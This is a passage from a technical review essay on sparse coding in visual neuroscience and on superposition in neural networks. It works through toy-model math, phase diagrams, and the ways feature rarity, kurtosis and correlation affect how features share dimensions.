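That complaint applies less to sparse coding, which requires its dictionary to reconstruct the image as well as produce a sparse code. A code made of differences between neighboring pixels would reconstruct the image badly. The sparseness penalty would shrink the small differences to zero, and these errors would accumulate because rebuilding a patch means adding many differences together. Olshausen and Field also filtered the finest detail out of their photographs, so the edge-like directions they found depend on reconstruction and preprocessing as well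 as on sparseness.

### Removing sparseness from the goal

In *Is sparse and distributed the coding goal of simple cells?*, Zhao (2004) tried a coding goal that doesn't favor sparse responses. Zhao optimized simulated cells to make their responses to natural images as far from Gaussian as possible, counting every kind of departure equally, so a flat distribution could score as well as a peaked one. Most of the resulting receptive fields were localized, oriented and bandpass, but some were spread out and had little orientation. Nearly all the cells had highly kurtotic responses, whatever the shape of their receptive fields. Zhao concluded that the high kurtosis of simple-cell responses may come from the images rather than from a coding goal.

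The result supports a cautious version of that conclusion. The goal didn't require peaked responses, so the images must have made them the most available departure from a Gaussian distribution. The result also confirms that high kurtosis doesn't guarantee an edge-like filter, although Zhao suspects that the odd receptive fields came from an artificial requirement that all the filters be at right angles. But the study can't show that simple cells have no sparse coding goal. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that maximizing non-Gaussianity on natural images is basically the same as maximizing sparseness. The two goals therefore predict nearly the same cells, and telling them apart would take inputs for which their predictions differ, such as the two-valued causes above.

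*Sustained Firing of Model Central Auditory Neurons Yields a Discriminative Spectro-temporal Representation* optimized simulated neurons to keep firing over time in response to natural sounds, a goal further removed from sparseness. Their population responses were still sharply peaked at zero, with long tails, like those of neurons optimized for sparseness.

Researchers also disagree about how sparsely real neurons respond. Graham cites recordings from the Allen Institute in which the visual cortex of mice responded very sparsely to natural scenes and movies. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes the responses of visual cortical neurons as distributed rather than strongly sparse. According to the literature it reviews, lifetime sparseness in the primary visual cortex is moderate, varies widely between neighboring cells and is no higher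 in the later visual area V4.

The retina's filters are round rather than oriented, which is another difficulty for the idea of a general sparseness goal. Graham considers this a fair objection, but replies that retinal filters respond more sparsely than other filters that remove the same amount of correlation. Graham also regards sparseness as one of several goals, which the brain need not fully optimize. That is plausible, but it makes the proposal harder to test, because any departure from sparseness can be attributed to another goal.

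### Edge filters in image classifiers

Artificial networks avoid part of this problem because their training objective is known. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. When researchers train one to classify photographs, the objective rewards correct labels and usually includes no term for how many units are active.

Ricci and colleagues compared the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, with filters that ICA and principal component analysis had learned from the same collection of photographs. AlexNet's filters were localized, oriented and bandpass, like those from ICA, while the principal components were spread across the whole patch. Ricci and colleagues also tracked the excess kurtosis of the first-layer filters' outputs during training in AlexNet and two other networks. It began near zero, rose sharply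 between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then leveled off. AlexNet's edge-like filters started to form during this rise.

So edge filters don't require a sparsity penalty. The near-zero starting kurtosis seems to conflict with the finding that variable contrast gives almost any filter a heavy-tailed response. Average brightness may explain the difference. The weights of a random filter don't usually sum to zero, so much of its response reflects the brightness of the patch, which has a rather flat distribution. Some of the later rise in kurtosis could come from the filters becoming less sensitive to brightness, and only the rest from them aligning with edges.

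Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested whether the first layer's filters depend on the task. They measured the filters' energy profile, which is how strongly the filters as a group respond to each principal component of the image patches. Trained networks were most sensitive to detail of intermediate coarseness and insensitive to very coarse or very fine detail. Training on random labels, which left no real categories to learn, produced nearly the same profile. For one standard network on three datasets, the correlation between the profiles from true and random labels was 0.90 to 0.96, and neither profile resembled that of the untrained filters.

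The networks did not need these filters either. When Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting values, deep networks performed about as well because later layers compensated. They attribute the common profile to how gradient descent, the step-by-step training procedure, responds to the variances and correlations of the pixels. In a simplified linear network, long training makes the first layer whiten its input. Real networks do this partially. The correlation between first-layer outputs ten pixels apart was about 0.2, compared with more than 0.5 for the original colors.

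Sparse structure in the images may still affect the filters, even though this explanation uses only variances and correlations. Rotating the set of filters, which replaces each filter with a mixture of the others, doesn't change the energy profile. Whitening leaves the same freedom in ICA. A set of edge filters and a scrambled set with no visible edges can therefore have identical profiles. The random-label result explains how sensitive the layer is to coarse and fine detail, but not why the individual filters look like edges.

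The non-Gaussian structure of images remains the better candidate explanation. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) compares networks trained to classify non-Gaussian inputs with networks trained on a "Gaussian clone", artificial data that has the same means and covariances but no other structure. Because the two datasets share these statistics, they can't explain why the representations learned from the non-Gaussian inputs performed better.

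### From edge filters to "almost any task"

Graham, a professor of psychological science who is writing a book on sparseness with David Field, draws a much broader conclusion from such filters. Graham writes that a system learning "almost any task from natural inputs" will almost inevitably arrive at sparse representations, even if its training does not require them. Graham's main example is early convolutional networks, which were trained only to classify but learned filters like those of sparse coding.

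The example supports the claim for the first layer of image classifiers, with two reservations. First, the experiments with frozen filters show that a network can learn the task without learning edge filters, so these filters are a common result of training, but the task doesn't require them. Second, the kurtosis measurements describe each filter's outputs across many patches, so they are evidence of lifetime sparseness but don't show that only a few units are active on any one image.

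Beyond the first layer, the argument is weaker. Graham reasons that the environment is sparse, so any system that represents it efficiently must be sparse too. But the four-neuron example shows that a layer can represent rare features without error while all its neurons are active on every input. Which code is efficient depends on whether units or activity are scarce. Graham also acknowledges that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are not designed to be sparse, and that intelligent machines don't need to be particularly sparse.

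## Superposition: how rare features come to share dimensions without any penalty

The four-neuron example began with eight overlapping directions already in place. To test whether ordinary training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data. They generated the features themselves, so they knew what each network had to represent.

### The toy model

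Each input x is a list of n feature values, which earlier sections called f. The features are independent. Each one is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1. The uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice, and Elhage and colleagues note that an exponential or power-law distribution would be just as natural.

The network compresses the n values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the list:

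h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The network reads feature i back along the same direction, Wᵢ, that it uses to store it. The list b contains one adjustable constant, or bias, for each output. Training looks for the W and b that minimize the average over inputs of

L = I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)².

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which stands in for how much the feature helps with a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful in a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

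Feature rarity affects training only through the data, since p appears in neither the network nor the loss. The loss also has no term for h, so it doesn't reward sparse activation vectors. If R is a rotation, replacing W with RW changes the activation vectors, but (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW, so every output stays the same. The loss is therefore the same whether an active feature activates one neuron or, after a rotation by 45 degrees, two. An L1 penalty on the hidden layer would favor using one neuron.

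### Why a linear model gains nothing from sharing

Before the ReLU, output j is

‖Wⱼ‖²xⱼ + (sum over i ≠ j of (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)xᵢ) + bⱼ.

The first term is the feature multiplied by the squared length of its direction. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction is not at right angles to Wⱼ.

Without the ReLU, the average loss has a simple formula. The best bias cancels the average error, so only deviations from the mean count. The features are independent, so products of different features' deviations average to zero. What remains is

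L = v × [sum over j of Iⱼ(1 − ‖Wⱼ‖²)² + sum over i ≠ j of Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²],

where v = p/3 − p²/4 is the variance of one feature. Elhage and colleagues reach the same two terms by adapting an earlier analysis of linear networks. They call the first one feature benefit, because it shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second is the cost of interference.

Both terms have the same factor v, so making the features rarer reduces the loss from ignoring a feature and the loss from interference in the same proportion. The best W is therefore the same at every p.

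*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that overlap never helps in the linear case when all features are equally important. With every Iⱼ = 1, the bracket is the sum of (1 − λ)² over the n eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. At most m of these eigenvalues can be nonzero, because the information passes through only m dimensions. Each zero eigenvalue adds 1, so the bracket is at least n − m. Giving m features perpendicular directions of length 1 and dropping the rest achieves this minimum.

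Some other arrangements do as well as this one. For instance, two features can share one dimension, each with weight 1/√2, but the network then stores only their sum and can't recover them separately. When importances differ, the linear model keeps the m most important features, much like principal component analysis.

### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU in place, Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active:

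L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²L₂ + … + pⁿLₙ.

Here Lₖ adds up the average losses for every possible choice of k active features. L₀ is the loss on an input with no features, and it is zero unless some bias is positive. L₁ is

L₁ = sum over i of Iᵢ∫(x − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ))² dx + sum over i ≠ j of Iⱼ∫ReLU((Wⱼ·Wᵢ)x + bⱼ)² dx,

with x running from 0 to 1. These are the same two forces as before, feature benefit and interference. But interference now costs something only when it is positive. If two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, their product Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative, and the ReLU turns the false reading into a correct zero.

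A negative bias also removes small positive interference. In the four-neuron example, the French and cooking directions have an overlap of ½, so a French sentence with a feature value of 2 gives a reading of 2 for French and a false reading of 1 for cooking. The other six readings are zero or negative. Doubling the squared length of every direction raises the two positive readings to 4 and 2, and a bias of −2 then lowers them to the correct values, 2 and 0. The correction is exact because a feature that is present always has the value 2. When values vary, the bias also removes weak signals from features that are present.

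For a fixed number of features, L₁ dominates as p approaches zero, because L₂ carries an extra factor of p. With 20 features and p = 0.01, inputs with exactly one active feature are about ten times as common as inputs with exactly two. But with 400 features and the same p, only 7 percent of inputs have exactly one active feature. L₁ can still be the most important term if each feature overlaps with only a few others, as Elhage and colleagues often found in their trained networks.

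*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the same division as two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is active and the network must avoid reading an inactive one as active too. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are active and distort each other's readings. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to p, the probability that it is active, while two independent features are active together with probability p². From this, the paper's appendix concludes that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a network uses superposition.

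That conclusion depends on the nonlinearity. Alternating interference is about as frequent as the feature itself, so it doesn't become less important as p falls. In the linear model, it cancels the whole advantage of sharing dimensions. Rarity favors superposition only after the ReLU and the biases have removed most of this interference.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single hidden number. One option is to dedicate that number to the first feature, W = [1, 0]. The network then reproduces the first feature exactly and outputs a constant for the second. The best constant is the feature's mean, p/2. Since the average of x² is 1/3 for an active feature, the expected cost is

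p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

The other option is to give the features opposite directions, W = [1, −1], with no bias. The hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, the network reads the smaller one as zero and reads the larger one too low by the value of the smaller. Each output is then wrong by that smaller value. The smaller of two uniform values has an average square of 1/6, so the total cost is

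p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

| p | Dedicated dimension | Opposite directions, with ReLU | Opposite directions, without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.0066 |

The first two losses are equal at p = 4/7. Below that, opposite directions give a lower loss, by a factor of about nine at p = 0.1 and about a hundred at p = 0.01. In the last column, even with the best biases, opposite directions give twice the loss of a dedicated dimension at every p.

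A better linear readout wouldn't fix the problem in the last column. Shi and colleagues consider features that are either 0 or 1, and find that the best linear decoder of x₁ − x₂ explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. In their version, opposite directions with a ReLU give a loss of 2p², and a dedicated dimension gives a loss of p if the network outputs zero for the dropped feature, so the two are equal at p = ½. If the network can output the best constant instead, the second loss falls to p − p² and the crossing moves to p = ⅓. The crossing at 4/7 therefore depends on uniform feature values, but the contrast between p and p² appears in both versions.

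Lengthening the opposite directions by just under 1 percent lowers the loss at p = 0.1 from 0.00333 to 0.00332. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. When both features are common and important, McGrath found a solution with both weights near 1/√2. Each output is then the average of the two features, so the outputs don't distinguish them. With equal importances, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for a dedicated dimension with a bias.

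The two-feature result extends to networks of any size. If a layer represents m features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest, placing one dropped feature opposite one of the m changes only the outputs for those two features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) use this construction in *Emergent phases of superposition* to show that, for independent features with small p, a layer without overlap is never the best one. Adding the feature lowers the loss by an amount of order p, while the interference raises it by an amount of order p². For equally important features with uniform values, the numbers above apply unchanged, so at least one shared dimension lowers the loss whenever p is below 4/7.

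### Five features in two dimensions

Training does find such arrangements. In their best-known demonstration, Elhage and colleagues gave networks with two hidden dimensions five features of different importance, and varied how often the features were active:

| Share of inputs on which a feature is zero | p | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | the two most important features have perpendicular directions, and the other three have none |
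| 80% | 0.2 | the four most important features form two opposite pairs, and the fifth has no direction |
| 90% | 0.1 | all five features have directions, arranged as a pentagon |

At 0 percent sparsity, the network does what a linear model would do. At 80 percent, the two opposite pairs are two copies of the arrangement W = [1, −1], at right angles to each other.

The pentagon is a new kind of arrangement because neighboring directions are only 72 degrees apart and have a positive overlap of 0.31. Its advantage depends on the bias. Suppose the five features are equally important, p is very small, and exactly one feature is active. Two opposite pairs reproduce four of the features perfectly and miss the fifth, for an average squared error of 0.067. A pentagon with directions of length 1 and no bias does hardly any better, at 0.064, because each active feature produces false readings in its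 two neighbors. A bias of −0.28 and a squared length of 1.37 reduce the error to 0.016.

In a separate experiment with five equally important features, Elhage and colleagues varied how rare one of them was. At p = 0.05 for all five, the network formed a regular pentagon. As one feature became rarer, its neighbors moved toward it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. The losses of the two arrangements cross at that point, so the best geometry changes abruptly even though the frequency changes smoothly.

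Larger networks behaved similarly. In a network with 20 features in 5 dimensions, each feature 30 percent less important than the one before, the less important features were the first to share dimensions. The most important ones began to share only as all the features became rarer. A network with 80 features in 20 dimensions gave essentially the same result at a larger scale.

### The phase diagram

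To separate the effect of importance from that of rarity, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's, I, from 0.1 to 10. They also varied p, which was the same for both features, from 1 to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

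The resulting map has three regions. In two of them, features are common, and the network represents only the more important feature, which is the first in one region and the second in the other. In the third, features are rare, and the two share the dimension in opposite directions. The boundaries between the regions are fairly sharp.

The costs worked out above predict where the boundaries should be. Ignoring the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Opposite directions cost (1 + I)p²/6, because each feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when both are active. For I up to 1, sharing is therefore cheaper when

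p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

At I = 1 the threshold is again 4/7. At I = 0.1 it is 0.16. A feature with a tenth of the importance has to be much rarer before sharing helps, because sharing also damages the reading of the more important feature. For I above 1 the two features swap roles, so the threshold at I = 10 is also 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues made a theoretical map of this kind by comparing the losses of W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and it resembled the map from training. They describe the boundary as a phase change because the lowest loss switches from one curve to another and its slope jumps. In McGrath's exact solution, however, the best weights change smoothly with p in some regions, which explains why the trained map looks blurred where the three regions meet.

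Several other researchers repeated the basic experiments and got the same results. One of them, Kshitij Sachan, also found that the phase diagram looks quite different when other activation functions replace the ReLU. This is expected if interference adds little to the loss because of the nonlinearity.

Shi and colleagues point out that the trained map shows the solutions training reached, which may not be the best available. The difference matters most for rare features, whose directions take longer to settle because the features appear in few training batches. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a repeat of the experiments that included 20 features in 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. After 1,500 training steps, about 8 percent of the features seemed to be in superposition at p = 0.05, and about 82 percent at p = 0.01. After 8,000 steps, every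 feature had its own dimension. A network that hasn't finished training can therefore look like a superposed one, which is a reason to distrust counts of overlapping directions from short training runs. The two-feature result is unaffected, because the calculation independently shows that sharing gives a lower loss.

### Fractions of a dimension

With many identical features, the networks form repeating patterns. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and divided 30 by the approximate number of features represented. As the features became rarer, this ratio fell from 1 but stayed at ½ over a wide range of p, where the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

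A similar measure applies to single features. The dimensionality of feature i is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / (sum over all j of (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²),

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The denominator counts how many features share that direction. A feature with its own dimension has D = 1, and a feature in an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In a triangle, where each overlap is −½, D is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The trained networks' values clustered at these fractions and at a few others, including ¾ for a tetrahedron and ⅖ for a pentagon. The total over all features can't exceed m, according to a result that Shi and colleagues review.

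These shapes often lie at right angles to one another, so features in different shapes don't interfere. Each feature can then interfere only with the few others in its own shape, which keeps the one-active term important even when many features are active across the layer. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the exact shapes are at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the triangle to store colors. It assigns red, green and blue to three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the feature values are the amounts of each primary. A dark red (⅓, 0, 0) then has the same two coordinates as a salmon (1, ⅔, ⅔). If a color may contain at most two primaries, salmon is excluded and the coordinates identify each color uniquely.

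The toy model's readout is weaker than this uniqueness suggests. For full red plus full green, its outputs with no bias are ½, ½ and 0, which correctly identify the primaries present but give the wrong amounts. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the easier task of identifying which features are active when each is either on or off. They prove that ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with a suitable bias, succeeds with high probability if the directions are spread evenly enough and the expected number of active features is at most of order m/log n. The biases in their construction are small and negative, like those that training produces.

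### How much a layer can gain from overlap

The two-feature case shows that some sharing is worthwhile, but not how many features a wide layer can hold. Guo and colleagues trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input (p = 0.005). In narrow layers, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had almost none, although all the features were statistically identical. The features with substantial directions always outnumbered the layer's m dimensions, so even these layers used superposition. As the layer became wider, more features gained substantial directions, until every feature had one.

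Dropping a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width. Representing it causes interference, which falls as the width grows and rises with the number of active features. By balancing these two effects, Guo and colleagues estimate that the width at which all features fit grows in proportion to np × log(1/p), where np is the average number of active features. This has the same form as a limit from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists from few measurements. Their experiments agreed with the estimate, and beyond that width the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

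Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove bounds on the gain for a related model. Three changes make it easier to analyze:

- The output function is an odd power, φ(t) = t^q with q = 1, 3, 5 and so on, in place of the ReLU.
- There are no biases.
- An active feature's value comes from a distribution that is symmetric around zero and has finite moments, so values can be negative.

The features are still independent, equally important and nonzero with probability p. Let G be the most that any choice of W can lower the loss, compared with a network that always outputs zero. Without overlap, G is of order pm, because the network can represent m features and representing each one lowers the loss by an amount proportional to p. In the linear case, q = 1, G is of order pm even with overlap.

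For general q, the theorem applies when m is large enough and n is greater than m^q. There are positive constants C₁ and C₂, which depend only on q and the distribution of values, such that

C₁ × min(pm^q, mp^(1/q)) ≤ G ≤ C₂ × pm^q.

If the distribution is also strongly log-concave, meaning roughly that the log of its density curves downward about as much as a Gaussian's does, then G is at most a constant times m as well.

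For p up to m^(−q), the upper and lower bounds have the same order, so the gain is of order pm^q. That is m^(q−1) times what a layer can achieve without overlap. For m = 10 and q = 3, leaving out the unknown constants, the bounds scale as follows:

| p | Without overlap | Lower bound with overlap | Upper bound with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
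| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.6 | 10 |

The power m^q arises because the output function shrinks small numbers relative to large ones. An m-dimensional space can hold m^q directions whose overlaps are all at most of order 1/√m. When one feature is active, each of the other outputs receives a false reading of about that size. The output function raises this reading to the power q, which reduces it to about m^(−q/2), and the loss squares the result, giving about m^(−q). Summed over m^q outputs, the squared false readings are only about as large as the signal from the active feature. If q = 1, the output function doesn't shrink small readings relative to large ones, and the advantage disappears.

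The experiments in the same paper, with q = 3, 6,000 features and widths of 10 and 15, show the predicted proportionality to p for very rare features. For more common features, there is a gap between the bounds, and the experiments don't settle which bound is closer. The theorem also concerns the best possible W. For their lower bound, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner build the directions from the algebra of finite fields, and they doubt that gradient descent would find anything so structured.

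## Is rarity what drives superposition?

Lowering p in the toy model produces superposition, but it changes three things about the data at once. Each feature is zero more often, its distribution has heavier tails, and any two features are active together less often. The toy model also uses independent features and reconstructs them through a ReLU. Varying these properties separately shows which ones superposition depends on.

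### Heavy tails without zeros

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, chose a task whose best solution they could derive exactly. The inputs are n independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis k. The target is a single number, v₁x₁² + … + vₙxₙ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has only m units. Each unit squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the total of these squares plus a bias. With the best bias, the average squared error is

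(k − 1) × [sum over i of (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)²] + 2 × [sum over i ≠ j of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²].

The first sum measures how badly the network represents the individual features, and the second measures interference. The factor k − 1 is the variance of xᵢ², whereas a product xᵢxⱼ of two different features has variance 1 whatever their distribution. Heavier tails therefore increase the loss from neglecting a feature, but not the loss from interference between two features.

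With two features of importance 1 and a single unit, reserving the unit for one feature gives a loss of k − 1. Sharing it equally between them gives a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1) at the best weights, which is lower exactly when k is above 3.

| Distribution of each feature | Kurtosis k | Reserved unit | Shared unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform, never absent | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.14 |
| zero on half of inputs, otherwise √2 or −√2 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
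| Gaussian | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| two-sided exponential, never absent | 6 | 5 | 2.86 |
| uniform on a tenth of inputs, otherwise zero | 18 | 17 | 3.58 |

The second row has many zeros and doesn't favor sharing, while the exponential row has no zeros and does.

Scherlis and colleagues prove that the same threshold holds for any number of features and units. They describe solutions by each feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it occupies (D in the previous section). If k is at most 3, the best solution gives one whole dimension to each of the m most important features and nothing to the rest. If k is above 3, the first part of a dimension given to a feature lowers the loss more than the last part does, so spreading dimensions over several features gives a lower loss.

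Rarity raises a feature's kurtosis, k, but k also depends on how the nonzero values are distributed. If those values average zero, k equals their kurtosis divided by p, the probability that the feature is nonzero. Sharing helps below p = 0.6 for uniform values, below p = ⅓ for values of fixed size and random sign, and at any p below 1 for Gaussian values.

The threshold of 3 is exact only for this task. When Scherlis and colleagues replaced squaring with ReLU or GELU (a smoothed ReLU) in both the network and the target, the trained networks' phase diagram kept its general shape. Superposition occurred more readily in the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues. With six features in three dimensions, the model put a feature in superposition even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

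Features don't need to be zero some of the time to share a dimension in the reconstruction model either. If two non-negative features point in opposite directions, with a ReLU and no bias, sharing gives a mean squared error of twice the average of min(x₁, x₂)², whereas dropping one feature gives an error equal to that feature's variance. If both features follow a one-sided exponential distribution with mean 1, neither is ever zero, and both options have an error of 1. Adding a bias of ½ to each output lowers the error from sharing to about 0.68.

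### When some features are more frequent than others

The same formula covers two independent features with different frequencies. For uniform values between 0 and 1, sharing costs p₁p₂/3. If p₁ is the larger frequency, this is cheaper than dropping either feature whenever

p₁ + ¾p₂ < 1.

Only one of two features therefore has to be rare for them to share a dimension. If one is present on 80 percent of inputs and the other on 10 percent, sharing gives a loss of 0.027, while dropping the rarer feature gives a loss of 0.031.

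In a layer with many features, frequency also affects which ones the network drops. Guo and colleagues trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features whose frequencies fell as a power of their rank. Narrow layers represented the more frequent features and left out the rarest. As the frequencies became more unequal, a layer needed more width to represent every feature, but its loss fell because frequent features took up more of the space and had less interference.

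Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, found the reverse in small networks with five features in two dimensions, trained from eight random starts per setting. When the features were equally important, the networks dropped the most frequent ones. One reader suggested that frequent features take up so much space that dropping one makes room for several rarer ones. Another suggested that the bias can stand in for a feature that is almost always present.

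Both suggestions are plausible for very common features. With uniform values, dropping a feature that is present with probability p adds an error of p/3 − p²/4, which rises until p = ⅔ and then falls. Dropping an always-present feature adds no more error than dropping one present on a third of inputs, and the always-present feature would interfere far more if kept. In one typical setting of Guo and colleagues, the most frequent feature was active on only about 0.5 percent of inputs. In that range, dropping a more frequent feature always adds more error. The two experiments may differ because they cover different ranges of p. Both results come from trained networks, though Guo and colleagues also derive an approximate best solution that drops the rarest features first.

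### The number of features active at once

Even when all features are equally rare, p alone doesn't determine how many of them a layer represents. The width needed to represent them all also depends on np, the average number of active features. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with 10,000 equally frequent features, an average of 50 of which were active at once, layers at least 350 wide represented every feature.

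Doubling the number of features at the same p would double both the number active on an average input and the estimated required width. Below this width, most of the loss comes from dropped features and grows in proportion to the number of active features. Above it, the loss comes from interference and grows roughly with the square of that number. So a narrow layer can leave many features without a direction even when p is low enough for sharing directions to reduce the loss.

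The number of active features can also vary between inputs. Guo and colleagues kept the average at 20 but made features tend to occur together, so some inputs had many active features and others had few. The width needed to represent all the features increased, even though each feature was exactly as rare as before.

### Features that occur together, or never do

Correlation between particular features has a stronger effect. Return to two features in one dimension, each present on 10 percent of inputs with a uniform strength. When both are present, their strengths are independent. The loss depends on how often they coincide:

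| The two features occur | Reserved dimension | Opposite directions, with ReLU | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| never together | 0.031 | 0 | 0.033 |
| independently | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| always together | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

If two features never occur together, a network can represent them as opposite directions along one dimension and recover both exactly with a ReLU. This remains true if each is present on half of all inputs, so sharing a dimension doesn't require rarity. Rarity also isn't enough to make opposite directions worthwhile. If the features always occur together, opposite directions are worse than reserving the dimension for one feature, however rare they are.

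In the last column, both features have the direction 1/√2, and each output is the average of the two values. This works well for features that always occur together, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. It needs no ReLU, but it loses the difference between the two features' strengths.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions because texts rarely discuss both, while the days of the week might do so because they are related.

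Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call interference between related features constructive when it improves the reconstruction. Their theory starts from a linear autoencoder. If n features vary along only m independent directions, because the rest of their variation is redundant, the best m-dimensional layer reconstructs all of them exactly. Subtracting the mean from each feature, the output for feature i is then

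‖Wᵢ‖²fᵢ + interference = fᵢ, so interference = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)fᵢ.

The interference supplies exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own direction leaves out. This argument does not depend on p, so it applies equally to common and rare features.

To test the idea on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 frequent words occurred in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. They trained the ReLU toy model on about 1.6 million of these lists. When the model had 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle with neighboring months close together, matching their correlations in the text. Although no two months were at right angles, a linear readout recovered them with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98.

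The network relied on context to reconstruct some words. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but in 81 percent of the real samples containing it, the other words improved the reconstruction. The ReLU was still useful because, with a negative bias, it suppressed false readings of "Beatles" in texts that had similar words but lacked the name.

Even with constructive interference, most words still needed the ReLU for filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout reached an R² of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout to reach it. Since 522 is less than 800, some of the frequent words may simply have had nearly separate directions.

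These results change the claim that superposition requires rarity, but they don't refute it for independent features. The linear argument doesn't apply to those, because they have no redundant variation. One can also object that n features with only m directions of variation amount to at most m separate quantities, and that representing them this way is ordinary principal component analysis. Prieto and colleagues accept the connection and count such analysis as a form of superposition, because their definition requires only that directions overlap and that some readout recovers the features.

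Their experiments also used rare features throughout, since most words are absent from most samples and the synthetic data were sparse. The experiments show that correlation changes how trained networks arrange rare features. For common correlated features, the argument relies on the theory of the best linear solution.

### What training reaches

Training doesn't always reach the best solution under the plain reconstruction loss. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) kept the data fixed, with 1,000 features whose frequencies were inversely proportional to their rank, and changed the weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. With strong weight decay, the number of features whose directions had substantial length was comparable to the number of dimensions. When they modified the rule to pull each direction toward length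 1, nearly all features had directions of substantial length. The same rare features thus led to weak or strong superposition, depending on the training rule.

Weight decay can instead encourage correlated features to overlap. Prieto and colleagues point out that the squared lengths of the feature directions sum to m in the linear solution, whereas representing n features separately and filtering the interference requires a sum of about n. In their experiments, they found that clusters of related words faded as they widened the layer and reappeared when they added weight decay.

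Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* that training a different network can also fail to use sparseness at all. The network's encoder computes m weighted sums of n data values and keeps only their signs, and its decoder is linear. Each data value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise Gaussian, scaled to variance 1. For large networks with m/n = r below 1, gradient descent follows the same path as on Gaussian data with no zeros and ends with the same error per value, 1 − 2r/π (0.68 at r = ½), whatever the value of p. This happens because each encoder unit adds up many data values, so the pattern of zeros averages out.

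The distribution of the nonzero values also matters. If they have a fixed size and a random sign, there are two natural solutions. A randomly rotated encoder again has an error of 1 − 2r/π, while an encoder that stores the sign of one data value per unit has an error of 1 − rp. The second is better only when p exceeds 2/π, about 0.64. Trained networks with r = 1 switched between the solutions at this point, so they used the structure of the data only when the data were *less* sparse. At p = 0.8, the error stayed at about 0.36 for a while before dropping to 0.2.

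Kögler and colleagues got a different result with a nonlinear decoder. When they applied an adjustable nonlinear function to each output, the error on sparse Gaussian data fell below the Gaussian value for every p between 0 and 1. The learned encoder still looked like a rotation, so the improvement came from the decoder. Adding layers to the decoder reduced the error further. The nonlinearity in the original network's encoder had not been enough to make use of the zeros.

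### The condition for sharing

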